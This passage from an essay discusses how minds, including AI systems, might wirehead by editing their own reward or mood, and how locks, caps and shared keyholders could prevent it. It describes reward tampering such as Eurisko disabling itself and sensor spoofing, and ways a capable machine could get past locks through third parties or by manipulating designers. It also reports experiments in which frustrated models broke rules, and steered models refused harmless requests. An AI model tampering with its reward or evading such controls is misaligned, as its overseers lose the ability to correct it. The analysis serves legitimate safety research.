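The mind can also revise the standard, provided it does so in response to reasons and while unedited. A commenter on *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* notes that some drift is correction, as when a value shifts because it conflicted with a mind's other values. On Armstrong's post, moridinamael suggested that a later self should argue its case to the earlier one, which would accept or reject the change. Viliam_Bur asked whether persuasion by hypnosis would count. It should not, and neither should a good mood supplied by the edit. Automatic revision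 would be no better. If the standard moved up by 0.05 every year to match the mind's latest self, the slide from 0.05 to 1 would still happen, over 19 years.

Some moral growth may depend on feeling. A callous person might need an edit that increased their sympathy before they could see what was wrong with being callous. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration offers a way to approve of such an edit in advance. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet appreciate fine wine, but they have a vague idea that it is worth appreciating. A callous person with a similar idea about sympathy could endorse the edit by their present standards. If they had no such idea, they would have to start with argument or experience.

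A refusal like Charlie's can rest on a bad forecast, just as approval can, and his certainty about the rest of time is probably a symptom of his depression. He may also have other values that favour treatment. Alicorn, replying to erratio, suggests that he might care about his family, whom his depression harms. He also doesn't need to know exactly what recovery would be like to choose it rationally. Rachel McKinnon makes the same point about gender transition, which can be a rational choice even for people who can't imagine the result, because the alternative for many people is severe depression and a risk of suicide.

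The fixed standard doesn't have to limit how good Charlie feels, either. It is meant to prevent large increases in the weight he gives his mood, and changes that would keep his mood from responding to events. A cure that let him enjoy good news and grieve over bad news would meet the standard.

The review step fits his case worst. To review the cure in an unedited state, he would have to become depressed again, and he would probably give the same answer as before. It would be kinder and more informative to let the cure continue, leave him free to stop it, and ask people who know him whether his moods now respond to events in his life. Even this version would not help a person who had always been miserable, understood the cure and still refused it. They would stay miserable, as they would under the ordinary rule that competent adults may refuse treatment.

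## Locking part of the reward system

An approval test protects a mind only if the mind can't skip it. One way to enforce the test is to lock a component of the reward system so that the mind can't change it on its own. Lenat did this by preventing Eurisko's rules from changing some of its code, and clinics do it by limiting how far patients can turn up a stimulator. A lock can cover the code that computes reward, the inputs that code reads, the maximum level, the speed of change, or the control that switches an effect off.

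### What each lock prevents

If the code is locked, a mind can't rewrite its standards so that everything scores the maximum. Yampolskiy quotes a story of Lenat's in which Eurisko changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries. It could then meet its goal by doing nothing, and Lenat would find the next morning that it had shut itself off. Locking those rules would have prevented this, but it would not stop a program from feeding them false data.

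Locking the inputs means preventing the mind from tampering with its sensors, records and memories. This is harder than locking code, because many inputs come from the world the mind acts on. In *The Wirehead Problem*, a talk on machine intelligence, Tyler imagines a machine that has to cool the planet and judges its success by a set of thermometers. It might put them in liquid nitrogen. Sealing the thermometers would not help much, since the machine could chill the air around them. Comparing them with satellite readings would make cheating harder, but the designers would have to anticipate each trick.

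A limit on how fast a mind can change its reward settings gives the mind, and anyone watching it, time to notice a mistake. If mood can rise by at most 0.1 units a day, going from 1 to 10 takes at least 90 days. The limit doesn't stop a mind that is willing to wait. It should apply only to changes away from the original setting, or a mind that regretted the change would need another 90 days to get back.

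Slowing edits down also helps with errors of judgement. Yampolskiy argues that a machine that judges its own edits with 99% accuracy would still go astray as soon as someone turned it on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second. This argument assumes that every decision is an edit to the reward function and every misjudged edit is a disaster, but mistakes do add up. The chance of judging *n* edits without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 edits. At one edit a month, that takes nearly six years, which leaves time to find and reverse a bad edit.

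Locking the off switch preserves a way to end an edit, because the mind can use the switch but can't remove or disable it. This fails if the edit leaves the mind unwilling or unable to use the switch, as when the models that Black and Bloom studied at UK AISI overdosed and needed a monitor to clear the steering. Like a monitor, a timer doesn't depend on the mind to end the edit, but it can end a helpful edit as well as a harmful one.

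### A ceiling on mood

In the earlier worked example, a mind whose work and mood were each worth 1 unit per step gave up work if its weight on mood, *w*, was more than 1 divided by the highest mood it could reach. With a lock that caps mood at *c*, the mind gives up work only if *w* is more than 1/*c*.

| Cap on mood | Weight on mood above which the mind makes the edit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
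| 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | No weight is enough |

With a cap of 2, a mind gives up work only if it cares more about mood than about work.

The threshold is lower if the edited mind can keep doing some of its work. If it keeps a share *k* of that work, the threshold becomes (1 − *k*)/(*c* − *k*), where *c* is the cap. With a cap of 2 and half the work kept, the threshold is one-third. The edit is then more tempting but does less damage.

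The threshold also falls when life is going badly. If a bad year halves the value of both work and mood, the unedited life is worth 0.5 per step. With a cap of 2, the threshold then drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A cap that is low enough in ordinary times may therefore fail when the mind is most unhappy.

Capping the reward at any useful level doesn't stop a mind that cares only about its reward signal from wireheading. Everitt and colleagues imagined a hedonistic chess program whose utility can never exceed 1, and it still wireheads by editing itself. Winning would also score 1, but the edit guarantees that score at every step.

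The calculation also leaves out repeated doses, which Qwen3-8B often took in free play. A lock has to cap the total active dose, because if it only limits each dose to 1 unit, and a dose lasts a day, a mind that takes one every hour can have 24 units active at once.

Edits to the weight, *w*, are harder to handle. In the earlier example of drift, where *w* started at 0.05 and rose by 0.05 with each approved edit, lowering the cap from 10 to 2 would only delay the full edit from the second step to the tenth. Locking *w* would stop the drift in a machine that stored it as a number, but in a person the weight is spread across many habits and attachments, so nobody would know what to lock.

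A mind might also get around the cap by lowering the rewards for its other actions. Yampolskiy describes a machine that raises the points for an action from one to a million. A cap would prevent that increase, but the machine could produce the same ratio between that action's points and the others' by cutting the points for all its other actions.

### The options in Yampolskiy's survey

Some of the solutions Yampolskiy reviews are locks, while others try to make locks unnecessary.

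| Option | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | A very capable machine may break in, use a third party or manipulate its designers |
| Let the mind edit it, but reset it after a short time | The mind can make one temporary edit after another |
| Make the mind feel revulsion at editing it | Much the same as for hiding it |
| Make the mind indifferent to such edits | Indirect actions and third parties can bypass the protection |
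| Police the mind from outside | Rules made for people may not work well on machines |
| Let minds compete, so that wireheads fall behind | A single dominant machine has no competitors |
| Have the mind learn its utility function | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie utility to the state of the world | Nobody knows quite how to do this |
| Rely on the mind to foresee the effects and refuse | It can't predict the effects perfectly |

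Yampolskiy thinks hiding the reward function is likely to work for machines less capable than people. People have never had direct access to their own neurons or DNA. Some stretches of the human genome have hardly changed over evolutionary time, which he takes as a sign that critical parts are left unaltered even in evolution. He has doubts about hiding the reward function from superintelligent machines. Such a machine might get around the lock, and he notes that a mind without access to its own reward function may be less capable than one with access.

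If an edit lapses after an hour but the mind can renew it immediately, the mind can stay edited all day. A lock that also requires 23 unedited hours before the next edit partly fixes this, because the mind then spends at most about 4% of its time edited.

The idea of indifference comes from Armstrong. The designers adjust the reward function so that the mind neither gains nor loses from a particular event, in this case a change to its goals. The mind then has no motive to wirehead. But like the ignorant agents in the formal models, it has no motive to prevent an accidental change either, so this option seems to need an ordinary lock as well.

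### Would a capable mind get around the lock?

Tyler thinks that walling off a superintelligent machine's utility function "seems destined to fail", because the wall comes between the machine and what it wants. He says that making the machine feel revulsion at changing its utility function would only give it a reason to hire a third party to make the change. Yampolskiy argues that a machine could get past a wall in the same way. This doesn't take great intelligence, since Portenoy's patient did something similar when she talked her relatives into returning her stimulator.

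The usual reply, which Tyler accepts, is to build a mind that does not want the change and so has no reason to hire anyone. It would judge changes to its goals by its current goals, as the realistic agents in the formal models do. Tyler expects it to be harder to make those goals represent the intended result rather than a stand-in for it, such as a counter.

Tyler noted in his talk that nobody had rigorously proved that real systems would keep stable goals once they could modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues have since proved a version of this for their realistic agents. They also expect a lack of desire to self-modify to be more robust than a barrier, because it would be hard to stop a very intelligent agent from finding a way around one. They advise against punishing every self-modification, since some are useful and a rule that permits only those may be hard to write.

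This reply works only for minds without the desire. A mind that values its own mood may want the edit by its present standards, so even a breakable lock is useful. In the earlier example, where mood could reach 10, the edit was worth 100*w* in total and the unedited life 10. A mind with *w* = 0.2 gains 10 units by breaking the lock, so it will leave the lock alone if the effort of breaking it outweighs that gain. A mind with *w* = 0.11 gains only 1 unit, so a much weaker lock is enough. The weaker the desire, the weaker the lock can be. But if the lock keeps getting easier to break as the mind becomes more capable, only a lack of desire will keep preventing the edit.

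### Protecting the sense of success

A person in a good mood can still notice a mistake in a sum. Someone who lost the ability to notice mistakes would keep making them, including when deciding whether to edit themselves again. The signal for success and failure may therefore need more protection than mood does.

In language models the two may be difficult to separate. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models to navigate mazes made of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. Reaching one emoji earned a reward and reaching another a penalty. The researchers extracted a steering vector for each and found that the two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions. Steering with the penalty vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, backtrack excessively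 and refuse harmless requests. Steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects.

The same scale also tracked whether answers were right. *How's it going*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the reward pattern was stronger when a maze-trained model answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering also worked on models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used an existing scale. If so, raising a model's mood along this scale could also make its work register as more successful than it is. The experiment doesn't show that such a model would miss more errors.

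*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* comes closer to testing this. Its researchers repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, which made its replies sound more frustrated, and tried several kinds of extra training to reduce the effect. They tested whether the model could still correct mistakes by putting an error in one step of a maths solution. They also gave the original and retrained models identical conversations full of rejections, followed by a chance to break a rule. The table shows how the retrained models' results differed from the original's.

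| Extra training | Frustration (0–10 scale) | Repairs of a wrong step (percentage points) | Rule-breaking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly narrated solutions, with practice at finding errors | −1.5 | +3 to +6 | −19 |
| Neutrally narrated solutions, with the same practice | −0.7 | About the same | −16 |
| Calmly narrated solutions, no practice | −0.8 | −2 to −3 | −12 |
| A joyful persona | −2.0 | −5 | −29 |
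| Documents presenting failure in a better light | −1.2 | −23 | −39 |

The joyful model also caught 24.5% of errors planted in its work, compared with 40.5% for the original. The model trained on documents about failure flagged errors in 21% of solutions that were already right, up from 10%. The model that practised finding errors became calmer without these losses, so improving a model's mood doesn't have to weaken its error correction.

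However, the two kinds of training that harmed error correction also reduced rule-breaking the most, so a developer who measured only mood and obedience would have chosen one of them. The Center for AI Safety reported that its euphorics made models happier without reducing their capabilities, but a general capability test might not reveal harm to error correction.

These results come from one model, and the researchers ran the joyful and failure-document training only once each. The joyful model may also have noticed errors but been less inclined to mention them. The researchers recommend keeping a model's functional welfare within a moderate range rather than making the model as happy as possible. Functional welfare here means welfare-like behaviour that varies with how well the model seems to be meeting its goals. A sensible lock for a mind that edits itself would allow a change to mood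 only if the mind still caught planted errors at the same rate.

The signal also has to affect what the mind does. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that treats pain as a check on faulty planning, describes the physician Paul Brand's attempts to build artificial pain for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Computerised gloves and socks detected dangerous heat and pressure, but patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Morphine can also weaken the link between pain and action. Some patients who take it after pain has begun say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. A lock that preserved only the sensation would not prevent that change.

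### When a lock becomes a trap

The essay concludes that people can't be trusted with a switch for pain, but acknowledges that people with chronic pain therefore can't turn it off even when it no longer serves as a warning. A lock on mood could similarly harm a mind whose normal state is miserable, or whose designers set the cap too low.

Keeping a mind in a bad state can also make it behave worse. In the experiments with Gemma, seven rejections raised the rate of rule-breaking from 49% to 65%, mostly because the model opened a forbidden answer key more often. A lock that kept a model frustrated might therefore cause some of the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

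One solution is to limit only how far the mind can raise its reward above the normal level, and let it return to that level from below whenever it likes. The Center for AI Safety reports that its measures reveal a zero point between experiences that are good and bad for a model, and that models try to end the bad ones when they can. The model that Berg and Kaiser tested removed imposed negative states but hardly sought positive ones, so it would probably have used this option without overusing it.

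Using the exit must not become a reward. The essay on pain quotes Tomasik's point that an agent rewarded for escaping injury would seek out danger to enjoy returning to safety. A mind that found relief especially pleasant could likewise lower its mood on purpose to raise it again. Limiting how often it can lower its mood would prevent this without closing the exit.

Leaving a mind a way out of a bad state may still not be enough. Models steered towards pain mostly failed to use the clearing tool, and someone who has always been depressed has no better normal level to return to. Both would need another person to notice and have the authority to help.

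### Who holds the key

A mind that holds the key to its own lock keeps its independence, but Brand's patients show how weak such a lock can be. A week's delay before the lock opens would make it stronger, but the mind should be able to leave a bad state without that delay.

A trusted person can respond to the details of a case and can refuse a request made during a craving. They can also give in, as the relatives of Portenoy's patient did, or abuse their position. Someone who controls another mind's mood can reward obedience and punish dissent more directly than any employer. They could also make the mind content with the arrangement, so its later consent would mean little. The risk is greatest when the keyholder profits from the mind's work. A company that ran emulated people might choose the mood that made them most productive, whether or not it was good for them.

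A public body has less reason to exploit any one mind, and it can publish its rules and hear appeals. But it would probably be slow, and a single standard would suit some minds badly. A government could also find it easier to adjust its citizens' reward systems than to deal with the causes of their discontent. Yampolskiy notes that societies already use law, religion and rehabilitation to discourage drug abuse and gambling. For machines, he is more hopeful about networks of connected minds, in which an unaffected mind could detect and correct wireheading in another. But if the minds are all copies with the same weakness, it may be hard to guarantee that any of them stays unaffected.

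Sharing the key reduces some of these risks. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to a bad request and a 20% chance of refusing a good one.

| Who must agree | Bad requests that succeed | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 20% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to approve a request does better on both counts than relying on a single keyholder, but requiring all three would block nearly half of the good requests. The advantage shrinks if the keyholders work for the same company or believe the same story.

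For a person, the three keyholders might be the mind itself, a friend and a doctor. A public body would then be more useful regulating keyholders than approving each change of mood. It could require a working way out of bad states and forbid keyholders to use mood as a reward or punishment. It would have to inspect the record of edits, not just wait for complaints, because a keyholder could have edited away the mind's wish to complain.
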